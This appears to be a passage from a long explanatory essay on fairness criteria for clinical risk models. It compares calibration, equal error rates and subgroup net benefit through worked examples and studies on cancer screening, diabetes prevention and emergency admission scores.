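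Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that even a perfectly fair prediction can violate almost every proposed criterion. In Hedden's example, each person has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and the task is to predict who will get heads. The fairest and most accurate method is to predict heads if the label is above 50%. The people are divided between two rooms, which stand for social groups.

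In a simplified version of Hedden's example, half of the coins in room 1 have a 90% chance of heads and half have 10%. In room 2, half have 60% and half have 40%. The expected share of heads is 50% in both rooms, so prevalence is equal. But the method, which predicts heads when the chance is above 50%, will correctly identify 90% of the people who get heads in room 1 and only 60% in room 2. The false positive rates are 10% and 40%, respectively. In Hedden's own version, only calibration holds among eleven criteria. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong. This conclusion is about predictions, and people can still use a fair prediction unfairly.

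Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas most models, including every medical risk model, predict what will happen to one person from data about other people. No patient has a label with their true risk, and a model may have more information about one group of patients than about another. Hedden's case shows that unequal sensitivity can arise without unfairness, but it does not show that this happened in a particular hospital.

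### Colorectal cancer models with and without race

Doctors can use a patient's risk of recurrence after colorectal cancer surgery to decide how closely to monitor them. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested whether leaving race out of a model that predicts this risk makes it fairer. They used the records of 4,230 patients who had surgery at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, between 2008 and 2013. They repeatedly fitted each model on four fifths of the patients and tested it on the rest. They set a low threshold, a 5% risk of recurrence within three years, because they judged a missed recurrence far worse than an unnecessary test.

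Without race, the model was well calibrated overall, but it was poorly calibrated for Black patients. Their calibration slope was 1.51, where 1 is ideal. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close together, so the model overstated the risk of low-risk Black patients and understated the risk of high-risk ones. Adding race, and letting its effect vary with cancer stage, brought the slope to 1.09. It also changed the error rates:

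| Group | Recurrence within three years | Miss rate without race | Miss rate with race | False positive rate without race | False positive rate with race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

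Adding race raised the overall miss rate only from 7.2% to 7.3%, so it mainly changed which patients were missed. White patients had more missed recurrences and fewer false alarms, and every other group had the reverse. The gap between the highest and lowest group false positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Someone who wanted calibration would therefore prefer the model with race, despite its less equal false positive rates.

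Khor and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each group. These models had the most equal miss rates, which differed by only 1.2 percentage points, but they were less well calibrated than the single model that included race. A hospital that compared only sensitivity across groups would therefore have chosen models with less trustworthy risk estimates.

The differences in miss rates are uncertain because few patients in the smaller groups had a recurrence. About 76 of the 554 Black patients had one, so the fall from 8.3% to 7.0% amounts to about one patient. Better calibration also did not always lead to better decisions. At the 5% threshold, the model without race gave Black patients a slightly higher net benefit, a measure that weighs detected recurrences against false alarms.

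### Scotland's emergency admission score

The SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the population, and general practitioners use it to identify patients who might benefit from extra care. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) checked the score's third version on about 4.3 million people. They compared groups by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, urban or rural residence, and mainland or island residence.

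The score was well calibrated in essentially every group, but the error rates varied. Thoma and colleagues define these rates unusually. Their false negative rate is the share of people below the threshold who had an emergency admission or died, and their false positive rate is the share of people above it who did neither, which equals one minus PPV. The results therefore do not show what share of each group's admissions the score missed.

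At a given threshold, a larger share of flagged people were false alarms among the under-25s than among the over-65s, and in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived. Among people who were not flagged, the over-65s were more likely than the under-25s to have an emergency admission or die. Some gaps were small in absolute terms. For example, the rate of admission or death among unflagged people differed by about one percentage point at most between urban and rural areas.

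Thoma and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in how scores are distributed. If flagged young people mostly score just above the threshold and flagged older people often score far above it, a larger share of the young people will be false alarms even though every score is accurate. They argue against changing the score to remove the gaps, because the change would make it worse at predicting admissions with no obvious gain in the population's health. They say a doctor who wants to find the people most likely to be admitted should use the same threshold for everyone.

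That advice is sound if the aim is to find the people at highest risk, but they may not be the people who would gain most from extra care. Many of the admissions of people with low scores were due to causes such as accidents and assaults, which a general practitioner may be unable to prevent. SPARRA also guides the use of limited time in general practice, which is the kind of decision for which Paulus and Kent think fairness matters. The study did not examine how doctors act on the scores, and Thoma and colleagues say it cannot identify which groups are at a disadvantage.

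### What calibration allows

A model can be calibrated within every group and still be useless for choosing whom to scan. Suppose groups A and B each contain 10,000 people, and a model gives everyone in A a risk of 2% and everyone in B a risk of 1%. If those figures match each group's average risk, the model is calibrated in both. With England's PLCOm2012 threshold of 1.51%, the programme would scan everyone in A and nobody in B. It would miss all 100 cases in B, including people whose smoking history should have given them priority.

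Long therefore treats calibration as necessary but not sufficient. People can also complain that a model exposes them to more error than necessary, or that someone chose a cruder model to make their group worse off. In the example, people in B could fairly object that the developers ignored smoking. A calibration check would miss this fault, but comparing sensitivity would reveal it, since sensitivity is 100% in A and 0% in B.

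Calibration also depends on which groups the developers check. A lung model might be calibrated for Black people as a whole only because it overstates the risk of Black women and understates that of Black men, and the errors cancel out. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that a Black woman cannot rely on her score merely because the model is calibrated by race. She also belongs to groups defined by sex, age and income, and her score may correspond to a different risk in each.

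No imperfect model can be calibrated in every possible group, because one such group is the people it got wrong. Some algorithms instead aim for calibration in many overlapping groups at once, as long as fairly simple rules can define those groups. This would help the Black woman if the rules used both sex and race, though it would still not make the score her own true risk. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) question the principle itself, arguing that a lack of calibration between groups is unfair in some cases but not in others.

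### Good ranking within groups and poor ranking across them

Researchers often check whether a model separates high-risk people from low-risk people by measuring how well it ranks the members of each group. But if a programme uses one threshold for everyone, the ranking across groups matters too. Halving every risk estimate in one group would leave the order within that group unchanged, but it would rank many of its sick members below healthy people from other groups.

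Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, examined this in PREVENT, an American formula for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease caused by narrowed arteries. They tested it on the health records of 166,088 people, of whom 1.8% developed the disease. They began with the concordance index, which takes pairs in which one person developed the disease before the other and measures how often the person who developed it first had the higher predicted risk. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Their new version for each group counts every pair with at least one member from that group, including pairs with someone outside it.

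| Group | Ranking within the group | Ranking that includes comparisons with other groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 |
| Private insurance | 0.787 | 0.816 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 |

When people were compared only with others in their own group, PREVENT ranked Hispanic and non-Hispanic people about equally well, with a difference of 0.010 in ranking accuracy. The difference rose to 0.066 when pairs of people from different groups were included. Between people with public and private insurance, it rose from 0.104 to 0.186.

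It is less clear which groups are worse off, because the results changed with the measure. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a similar measure that ignores when the disease developed and compares people who had it with people who did not. For people with public insurance, the figure rose from 0.676 within the group to 0.825 with cross-group pairs, whereas it had fallen on the first measure. Hispanic people had the better cross-group ranking on the first measure but the worse one on the second, at 0.710 compared with 0.785 for everyone else.

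Differences of this kind can also arise when every estimate is accurate. If heart disease is much less common in one group than in another, people in the first group who develop it will often have had lower scores than people in the second who stay healthy. The PREVENT results therefore do not show that the formula is unfair to any particular group. These ranking measures also do not show whether people with the same score had the same risk. Researchers would have to compare predicted and observed risk in each group to find that out.

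## The view that fairness lies in the benefits and harms people receive

A hospital can equalize a model's sensitivity across groups, or calibrate the model in each group, without learning whether any patient is better off. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues argue that people should judge a model by its effects on patients, such as the years of life that screening adds and the cost and distress of unnecessary tests. They call this position consequentialist, after the ethical theories that judge actions by their results.

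Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, argue that developers should try to maximize the expected benefit for each group separately. They recommend a model that predicts well and is calibrated in each group, with a threshold based on how much good and harm the treatment does. Defenders of calibration recommend much the same thing, but for a different reason. Pfohl and colleagues value calibration because it usually leads to better decisions. When it doesn't, as with Khor and colleagues' colorectal cancer models for Black patients, the decisions matter more than calibration on their view.

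### From the value of each outcome to a threshold

Screening a person for a disease has four possible results, and each has a value for that person. Let a be the value of a true positive, b of a false positive, c of a false negative and d of a true negative. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which the values are quality of life on a scale up to 100. A healthy person has a quality of life of 100 without treatment (d) and 96 with unnecessary treatment (b). A sick person has 94 with treatment (a) and 34 without it (c).

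Suppose a patient's risk of having the disease is t. On average, flagging this patient leads to a quality of life of 94t + 96(1 − t), and not flagging them leads to 34t + 100(1 − t). The two are equal when 60t = 4(1 − t), which gives t = 4/64, or 6.25%. Patients above that risk do better if the model flags them, and patients below it do better if it does not. In general, the best threshold satisfies:

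t / (1 − t) = (d − b) / (a − c)

The right-hand side is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a detected case, so this is Long's formula in another form. At 6.25% the ratio is 1/15, so the benefit of one detected case equals the harm of 15 false alarms.

Preventive drugs need a slightly different calculation, because people at higher risk have more to gain from them. Pfohl and colleagues assume that statins, which lower cholesterol, reduce everyone's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke by 27.5% and are equally burdensome for everyone. One threshold in American guidelines is a risk of 7.5%. If 100 people at that risk take statins for ten years, the drug prevents about two heart attacks or strokes (7.5 × 0.275). Choosing this threshold therefore implies that the side effects and inconvenience for 100 people are about as bad as two heart attacks or strokes.

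### Net benefit

The same four values give the model's overall effect on a group. Compared with flagging nobody, each true positive adds a − c and each false positive takes away d − b. In a group of N people with TP true positives and FP false positives, the average gain is:

[(a − c) × TP − (d − b) × FP] / N

Dividing by a − c expresses the gain in detected cases instead of quality of life. The ratio (d − b)/(a − c) then appears in front of the false positives, and it equals t/(1 − t), so:

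net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Researchers can calculate net benefit without knowing all four values, as long as doctors and patients can agree on a reasonable threshold. If they can't, researchers can plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which gives a decision curve. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so if a model's net benefit is negative in some group, that group would be better off without it.

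### Equal sensitivity with net harm

At a threshold of 5%, t/(1 − t) is 1/19, so the benefit of one detected case equals the harm of 19 false alarms. The table applies this weighting to the invented groups A and B, each with 10,000 people. The last column uses the less accurate model, which has a false positive rate of 20% in B.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, less accurate model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
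| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| True positives | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| False positives | 980 | 990 | 1,980 |
| False positives divided by 19 | 52 | 52 | 104 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 people | 128 | 38 | −14 |

Screening with the first model does as much good in A as detecting 128 cases with no false alarms, and as much good in B as detecting 38. Screening with the less accurate model harms B overall. It still finds 90 of the 100 cases, but the 1,980 false alarms do as much harm as detecting 104 cases does good. Sensitivity is 90% in both groups, so an audit of sensitivity would show no problem.

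Net benefit is positive only if positive predictive value is higher than the threshold t, which means fewer than (1 − t)/t false positives for each true positive. The less accurate model has a positive predictive value of 4.3% in B, just below the 5% threshold, so it causes net harm there.

This could not happen if the hospital used a calibrated score and the same 5% threshold for everyone, because each flagged person would have a risk of at least 5%. It could happen if the score overstated risk in B, or if the hospital had lowered B's threshold to achieve equal opportunity.

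If the hospital then raised B's threshold again, lowering sensitivity to 70% and the false positive rate to 8%, it would miss 20 more cases but spare 1,188 healthy people a false alarm. B's net benefit would rise from −14 to 28. Anyone who insists on equal sensitivity would have to oppose this change, even though it would make B better off according to the values that the 5% threshold implies.

Equalized odds does not prevent net harm either. A model that flags everyone satisfies equalized odds, but at this threshold its net benefit would be −316 in group A and −421 in group B. Coots and colleagues argue more generally that equalizing error rates can harm members of every group, and they illustrate this with lung cancer risks in the United States.

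### Why net benefit cannot show which group is worse off

Net benefit can show whether a model helps a group, but comparing it between groups is misleading. With the first model, A's net benefit is more than three times B's, largely because A has twice as many cases to find, but A still has more disease. If the programme closed, both groups would have a net benefit of zero, although A would have 200 untreated cases and B 100.

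Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, trace the problem to a term that drops out of the derivation. A group's average quality of life depends partly on how many of its members are sick, whatever the model does. Researchers can ignore this when they compare two models in the same group, because it is the same for both. It is not the same for two groups with different prevalence. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore put it back:

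subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

The first part, 1 − prevalence, is the share of the group without the disease, and describes how well off the group is before anyone uses the model. The second part is the ordinary net benefit multiplied by λ, which represents how well the treatment works. λ is (a − c)/(d − c), the share of the loss from untreated disease that treatment recovers. If λ is 1, treatment makes a sick person as well off as a healthy one, and if it is 0, treatment is useless. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest estimating λ from how much the treatment reduces the risk of a related bad outcome, such as death from the disease.

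A subgroup net benefit of 1 means the disease places no burden on the group, either because nobody has it or because treatment fully cures everyone who does and there are no false alarms. A value of 0 means everyone has the disease and nobody gets treatment. If λ is 0.2 in the invented example, the first model raises A's net benefit from 9,800 per 10,000 without screening to 9,826, and B's from 9,900 to 9,908. A gains more but remains the worse-off group.

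However, a smaller gap between the groups is not always an improvement. The gap is 100 without screening, 82 with the first model and 71 with the less accurate model, which harms B. Choosing the model with the smallest gap would therefore make B worse off and do nothing extra for A. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues avoid this by aiming to maximise the subgroup net benefit of the worst-off group. They object to the levelling down that strict equality can cause, where a model gets worse for the better-served group without getting better for the other.

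Helping the worst-off group requires a sacrifice from the others only when there are too few scans or treatment places for everyone who would benefit. Otherwise, each group can have the model and threshold that are best for it, which also gives the population as a whole the greatest benefit.

### Diabetes prevention and lung screening in UK Biobank

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their first model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer high-risk people to a programme of diet and exercise. They used a threshold of 15%, and set λ at 0.58 because one such programme had cut the incidence of diabetes by 58%. Of the 477,558 people, 94.3% were white, 2.1% Asian and 1.6% Black. The table shows the results for the model that included ethnicity, with subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people.

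| Group | Developed diabetes | No programme | With the model | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 6.2% | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 4.3% | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 3.2% | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 2.0% | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The gap between white and Asian people narrowed by about 11%, from 421 to 373, a reduction of 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). Any reasonably good model would be expected to narrow it somewhat, because a group with three times as much diabetes has more to gain from preventing it. But the model without ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk and gave them 32 fewer units of benefit, so more than half of their gain depended on including ethnicity.

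Referring a random 5% of people to the programme also narrowed the gap between white and Asian people by 25, but it harmed both groups, since most of the people referred were not going to develop diabetes. These real data show that the gap can shrink while both groups become worse off, so its size is a poor goal.

Coots and colleagues found that including race in a diabetes risk model made little difference to the total benefit of screening. They used data on about 18,000 American adults and assumed that people should have a blood test if their predicted risk of diabetes was at least 1.5%. The model without race was badly calibrated, understating risk for Asian people and overstating it for white people. But the models with and without race made the same recommendation for 94% of people, and most of the rest were close to the threshold, where a test does about as much good as harm. Adding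 race increased the total benefit by only 0.2%.

The two results are compatible. A blood test is such a small burden that the threshold for it is very low, and most people are well above or below it whichever model doctors use. A 15% threshold, by contrast, is much higher than the average risk in any of the British groups. Asian people whose true risk was slightly above it could easily miss out if the model understated their risk. Poor calibration in one group is a reason to look at the decisions made for that group, but the size of the error does not show how much benefit people lose.

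The second UK Biobank model selected people for lung cancer screening, using a six-year risk threshold of 1.5%. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues set λ at 0.20, based on how much screening reduces deaths from lung cancer, and compared five equal groups ranked by area deprivation. Without screening, the subgroup net benefit was 9,933 in the most deprived fifth and 9,975 in the least deprived. Screening raised it by 5.0 in the most deprived fifth and by about 1 in the least deprived, so the gap narrowed from 42 to 38.

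At that threshold the model flagged 4.8% of people. The researchers then assumed there were only enough scans for 3% or 1% of people, and tried combinations of thresholds, one for the most deprived fifth and one for everyone else. They kept only the combinations where improving the result for the most deprived would reduce the benefit to the whole population. Under the 3% limit, the benefit to the whole population varied by just 0.8 per 10,000 across these combinations, while the result for the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. Under the 1% limit, the differences were 0.7 and 2.8.

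The fall in the average for the whole population understates how much the other groups lose when a decision-maker favours the most deprived. It is the average of the five groups, so if it falls by 0.8 while the most deprived fifth gains 4.2, the other four fifths must lose about 2 each. In total, they lose roughly two units of benefit for every unit that the most deprived gain. A decision-maker who favours the most deprived this much has to believe that a given improvement in health matters about twice as much for people in the most deprived areas as for everyone else.

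### An earlier start to mammograms for Black women

Programmes can also screen groups on different schedules to narrow a gap in deaths. *Reflecting on 20 years of breast cancer modeling in CISNET* puts breast cancer mortality in the United States 40% higher among Black women than among White women. In *Identifying Equitable Screening Mammography Strategies for Black Women in the United States*, Chapman and colleagues (2021) used an established simulation model to compare schedules for women born in 1980. The model used separate figures for Black and White women for breast cancer types, breast density, mammogram accuracy, treatment effects and deaths from other causes.

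With a mammogram every two years from age 50 to 74, 17.62 of every 1,000 Black women and 14.33 of every 1,000 White women would die of breast cancer, according to Physician's Weekly's *Should Black Women Start Breast Cancer Screening at a Younger Age*. The same schedule would leave a gap of 3.29 deaths per 1,000. Cowen (2021), in *Earlier breast screening for Black women may reduce racial mortality gaps*, quotes the researchers as concluding that "equivalent interventions may yield inequitable outcomes."

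Starting biennial breast screening at 40 for Black women and 50 for White women reduced the gap in breast cancer deaths between them by 57%, which would leave it at about 1.4 deaths per 1,000. AuntMinnie's *Starting biennial breast screening at age 40 saves Black lives* reported this as a 57% cut in Black women's cancer deaths, but 57% is the reduction in the gap. Black women's deaths would fall by about 1.9 per 1,000, or 11%.

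The value of screening Black women earlier was unclear in advance. Chapman told AuntMinnie that Black women tend to get breast cancer younger, have different types of it and receive worse treatment, all of which can increase the benefit of screening early or often. But they also die earlier from other causes on average, which reduces that benefit.

Chapman and colleagues defined the fairest schedule as the one that gave Black women the balance of benefits and harms closest to that of White women screened from 50 to 74, rather than the one that saved the most lives or removed the gap. The harms included false positives and overdiagnosis. Starting at 40 came closest. Starting at 45 produced more benefit for the resources used, so efficiency alone would not have favoured 40.

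The result comes from a single simulation model, and which schedule was fairest depended on how well treatment works for Black women in practice. The less effective their treatment was, the more screening they could have before their balance of benefits and harms became worse than White women's. More screening can therefore partly compensate for worse treatment, but it would be odd to rely on it, because Black women would have more mammograms and false alarms while their treatment stayed worse.

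Another way to choose starting ages is to begin screening each group when its risk reaches the same level. *Race and Ethnicity–Adjusted Age Recommendation for Initiating Breast Cancer Screening* did this with the risk of death from breast cancer. Black women reached the risk level of 50-year-old women in general at age 42, and Asian and Pacific Islander women reached it at 61. This method applies the single-threshold principle to age, and for Black women it leads to nearly the same advice as the simulation. For Asian and Pacific Islander women, it means starting eleven years later than a general starting age of 50, which is fair only if they lose little by waiting.

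In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, lowered its recommended starting age for mammograms to 40 for all women, with screening every two years until 74. Federal law requires private insurers to cover preventive services that the panel recommends at grade B or higher, so its advice affects access to screening. *A Catchment and Location-Allocation Analysis of Mammography Access in Delaware, US* describes the earlier debate, in which some researchers wanted the panel to recommend a start at 40 specifically for Black women. The new schedule is the one that Chapman and colleagues had considered fairest for Black women, but it also applies to White women. The 57% reduction assumed that White women would start at 50, so the gap will probably narrow by less.

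### How rarely researchers measure benefit

Most fairness research does not measure benefit. In the review by Matos and colleagues, the only metric that does is subgroup net benefit. Two others seem to draw on similar reasoning, but their inventors did not present them that way or design them for medicine. The published version of the review (2026) lists 63 metrics from 42 studies. Researchers explicitly defined only 19 of them for health care, and many of the rest come from computer science, where researchers often test them on lending or predictions of reoffending.

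Matos and colleagues advise against equalized odds because it combines two error rates and is hard to interpret. They accept comparisons of sensitivity if researchers also report false positive rates. They consider subgroup net benefit particularly relevant but want more tests of it in practice. They suggest a minimum acceptable performance for every group rather than equality regardless of the consequences.

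Reviews of what researchers report show a similar pattern. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) counted 184 uses of fairness metrics based on performance, such as accuracy and error rates, and 84 uses of metrics based on parity. Only nine assessments considered calibration. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examined 45 widely cited papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, though some compared the models' accuracy between groups. The heart disease papers went back to 2013, when few such metrics existed, but the COVID-19 papers all dated from 2021 or later.

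Convenience probably explains part of this. A researcher can calculate sensitivity from the model's output and the patients' diagnoses. Net benefit also requires a defensible threshold, and subgroup net benefit requires an estimate of how well the treatment works. In a summary for general readers, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers routinely report subgroup net benefit.

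### Who decides what each outcome is worth

The need for a threshold is also an objection to the whole approach, because the choice of threshold can change the answer. In group B, the first model has a net benefit of 38 at a threshold of 5%. At 10%, where one detected case is worth only nine false positives, the same 90 detected cases and 990 false positives give a net benefit of −20. A doctor who considers a false positive a minor inconvenience would conclude that screening helps group B, while a patient who dreads a biopsy might conclude that it harms the group.

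Clinicians disagreed widely about the threshold for ADNEX, and patients may have quite different views from clinicians. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the values behind a model are those of the patients it affects, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If a hospital consults mostly members of the majority, it may impose their values on everyone else.

Coots and colleagues admit that choosing the values is difficult and may mean reconciling people who want different things. They still think it is better to state the values, estimate the effects and argue about the trade-offs openly. Using a simpler measure doesn't avoid the choice, because comparing only sensitivity gives false alarms a value of zero. A decision curve shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice. For the first model in B, screening is worthwhile at any threshold below 8.3% and harmful above it, so people who disagree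 about the exact threshold may still agree about the programme.

### Whether one exchange rate fits everyone

Even if two groups have the same threshold, a detected case may be worth more in one than in the other, because the threshold fixes only the ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the benefit of a detected case. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' example, treatment raises a sick person's quality of life by 60 points in group 1 and 45 in group 2, and a false alarm lowers quality of life by 4 points in group 1 and 3 in group 2. The ratio of harm to benefit is 1/15 in both groups, so both thresholds are 6.25%. But a unit of net benefit is worth 60 points in group 1 and 45 in group 2, so the two groups' net benefits should be converted to a common unit before they are added.

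They then compare a model with a policy of treating everybody. The two groups are the same size, and half of each has the disease. The model's specificity is 98% in both groups, and its sensitivity is 90% in group 1 and 98% in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net benefit of the model | 0.449 | 0.489 | 0.469 |
| Net benefit of treating everybody | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
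| Effect of choosing the model on quality of life | −1.04 | +1.02 | −0.01 |

The model has the higher average net benefit, but treating everybody gives a slightly higher average quality of life. The difference is only a hundredth of a point, so the example proves that a reversal is possible but doesn't show that reversals are usually large. A programme can easily solve this by using the model in group 2 and treating everybody in group 1. The problem is more serious when a programme must have the same policy for everyone.

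Wang and colleagues show that a reversal can occur only if the model is better than the alternative in one group and worse in the other, so they recommend calculating net benefit separately for each group as a warning sign. Vickers and colleagues are more cautious and would look at the whole population first, because subgroups often have too few patients to support a separate conclusion.

Subgroup net benefit has a similar weakness. Its unit is the difference between being healthy and having the disease untreated. If untreated disease is worse for one group, perhaps because its members usually have a more aggressive form, then one unit represents more suffering in that group. Someone comparing the two totals could then misidentify which group is worse off. Letting λ and the threshold vary between groups, as Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allow, does not make the units equal.

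### Whether a larger total can excuse a wider gap

People who agree about the benefits and harms can still disagree about how to distribute them. Coots and colleagues describe consequentialism as maximizing total benefit. Taken literally, this would allow a programme to move scans from a deprived area to a prosperous one whenever the prosperous area gained slightly more than the deprived area lost. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues would give priority to the worst-off group. Applied strictly, that rule would accept a large loss for everyone else in return for a tiny gain for the worst-off. They do not apply it so strictly, and treat the balance between total benefit and priority for the worst-off as a subjective decision for those who run the programme.

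The conflict is unavoidable for kidney transplants in the United States, where the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years in 2021. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers might want some equality between racial groups in who gets a kidney, even if this sometimes puts a healthier Black patient ahead of a sicker White one. They object to achieving this with a formula that underestimates Black patients' kidney function. Doctors use the same estimates to diagnose kidney disease and choose drugs, so an underestimate could lead to unnecessary treatment. Under their approach, the estimate should be accurate, and the rules for allocating kidneys should state any priority explicitly.

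The gap can also widen without anyone losing. Suppose a new model helps a well-off group a great deal and a worse-off group only a little. Pfohl and colleagues' goal of the greatest benefit for each group permits this, and withdrawing the model would harm both. But they point out that a calibrated model may still predict poorly for one group, whose members could then benefit more if the model had better data or better predictors. Matos and colleagues add that a group that gains little initially may be the first to lose out as the model's performance declines over time. A hospital could therefore have good reason to use the model immediately and still have an obligation to provide a better one for the worse-off group.

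## Do unequal miss rates show a faulty model or groups with different risks?

A model that misses a larger share of cancers in one group may be misjudging that group's risks, in which case a better model would find more of the group's cancers. But the model may also be right about everyone's risk, with a larger share of that group's cancers occurring in people at low risk. The programme could then find those cancers only by scanning many people who can expect more harm than good from a scan. Both cases can produce the same miss rate, so choosing a remedy requires other evidence.

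### An accurate model with unequal miss rates

Suppose groups A and B still have 10,000 people each, but with different risks than before. In A, 5,000 people have a 4% risk of lung cancer and 5,000 have a 1% risk. In B, 2,000 people have a 4% risk and 8,000 have a 1% risk. The model estimates everyone's risk exactly, and the programme scans people whose risk is 2% or above.

| | Group A | Group B |
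| --- | --- | --- |
| People at 4% risk (scanned) | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| People at 1% risk (not scanned) | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Cancers among those scanned | 200 | 80 |
| Cancers among those not scanned | 50 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The model misses half of B's cancers and a fifth of A's, even though every estimate is correct and two people with the same risk always get the same decision. B's sensitivity is lower because so many of its members have a 1% risk, and together they have as many cancers as the 2,000 people at high risk.

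Raising B's sensitivity to 80% means finding 128 of its 160 cancers, 48 more than now. All the remaining cancers are among people at 1% risk, so the programme would have to scan 4,800 of these people. A 2% threshold implies that one detected cancer is worth 49 false alarms, but these extra scans would produce 99 for each cancer. B's net benefit would fall from 41 per 10,000 people to −8, which is worse than no screening by the programme's own threshold.

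A 1% risk of lung cancer may be serious enough to justify a scan, but that would be a reason to lower the threshold for everyone, not just for B, because the 5,000 people in A have the same 1% risk.

### What a perfect risk estimate guarantees

In their 2025 paper on subgroup evaluations, Pfohl and colleagues worked out how general this result is. They took the best possible model to be one that gives the true probability of disease for anyone with a given set of inputs, and asked whether it must have equal error rates across groups under different assumptions about how the groups differ.

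Under some of the assumptions, the model's inputs cause the disease, as smoking causes lung cancer. Under the others, the disease causes the inputs, as a tumour causes a shadow on a scan. The table uses lung cancer as an example and gives the results for the best model that is not given each person's group.

| Assumption | What it means | Calibrated in each group? | Equal sensitivity and false positive rates? |
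| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | The groups have different smoking histories, but the same history carries the same risk in both | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome shift | The groups have the same smoking histories, but something unmeasured, such as dirty air, makes the same history riskier in one | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Label shift | One group has more tumours, but tumours look the same on a scan in both groups, and so do healthy lungs | Not guaranteed | Yes |
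| Presentation shift | Tumours are equally common in both groups, but the scans of sick or healthy people look different | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

If both kinds of difference within a family occur together, the best model guarantees neither property.

Label shift is the only case with equal error rates, because if tumours look the same in both groups, the same share of them will cross any threshold. This is true of any model that uses only the scan, even a bad one. The first version of groups A and B, with equal sensitivity and specificity, fits this pattern.

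Even this guarantee disappears if the model uses a person's group as an input. An ambiguous shadow is less likely to be cancer in a group where cancer is rare, so the most accurate model would give it a lower risk there. That model is calibrated in every group under all the assumptions, but none of them guarantees equal error rates. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, adding group membership to the model generally improved net benefit where membership was informative, but it often raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, or the reverse.

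These results show that an auditor has no reason to expect equal error rates from a good model, though they don't rule them out. This is especially true of eligibility for lung cancer screening, because the rules and models rely heavily on smoking, which is a cause of the disease.

Pfohl and colleagues also propose a way to find the source of a gap. The analyst weights people so that the whole population has the same mix of risk factors as one group, then compares the two. A simpler version works for A and B. If A is weighted to match B, with 20% of people at high risk and 80% at low risk, A's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, the same as B's. The mix of risks therefore accounts for the entire gap. Any remaining gap would have to come from something other than the measured risk factors.

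A poor model can also pass this test. A lung model that ignored smoking could predict equally badly in both groups for people with the same smoking history, and the reweighting would then remove the gap. So the test helps to explain a gap but does not show whether a better model would narrow it. Pfohl and colleagues' results also assume that the data represent the population in question and record its outcomes without bias.

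### Who qualifies for a lung scan in the United States

The United States uses a simple rule for lung screening rather than a risk model. Since 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended a yearly CT scan for people aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years of smoking and either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Twenty pack-years could be a pack of cigarettes a day for 20 years or half a pack a day for 40. Medicare, the public insurance for older people, applies the same smoking criteria up to age 77, according to the American Lung Association's *USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Recommendation Toolkit*. The 2013 rule required 30 pack-years and a minimum age of 55. The Task Force hoped the looser criteria would reduce racial disparities.

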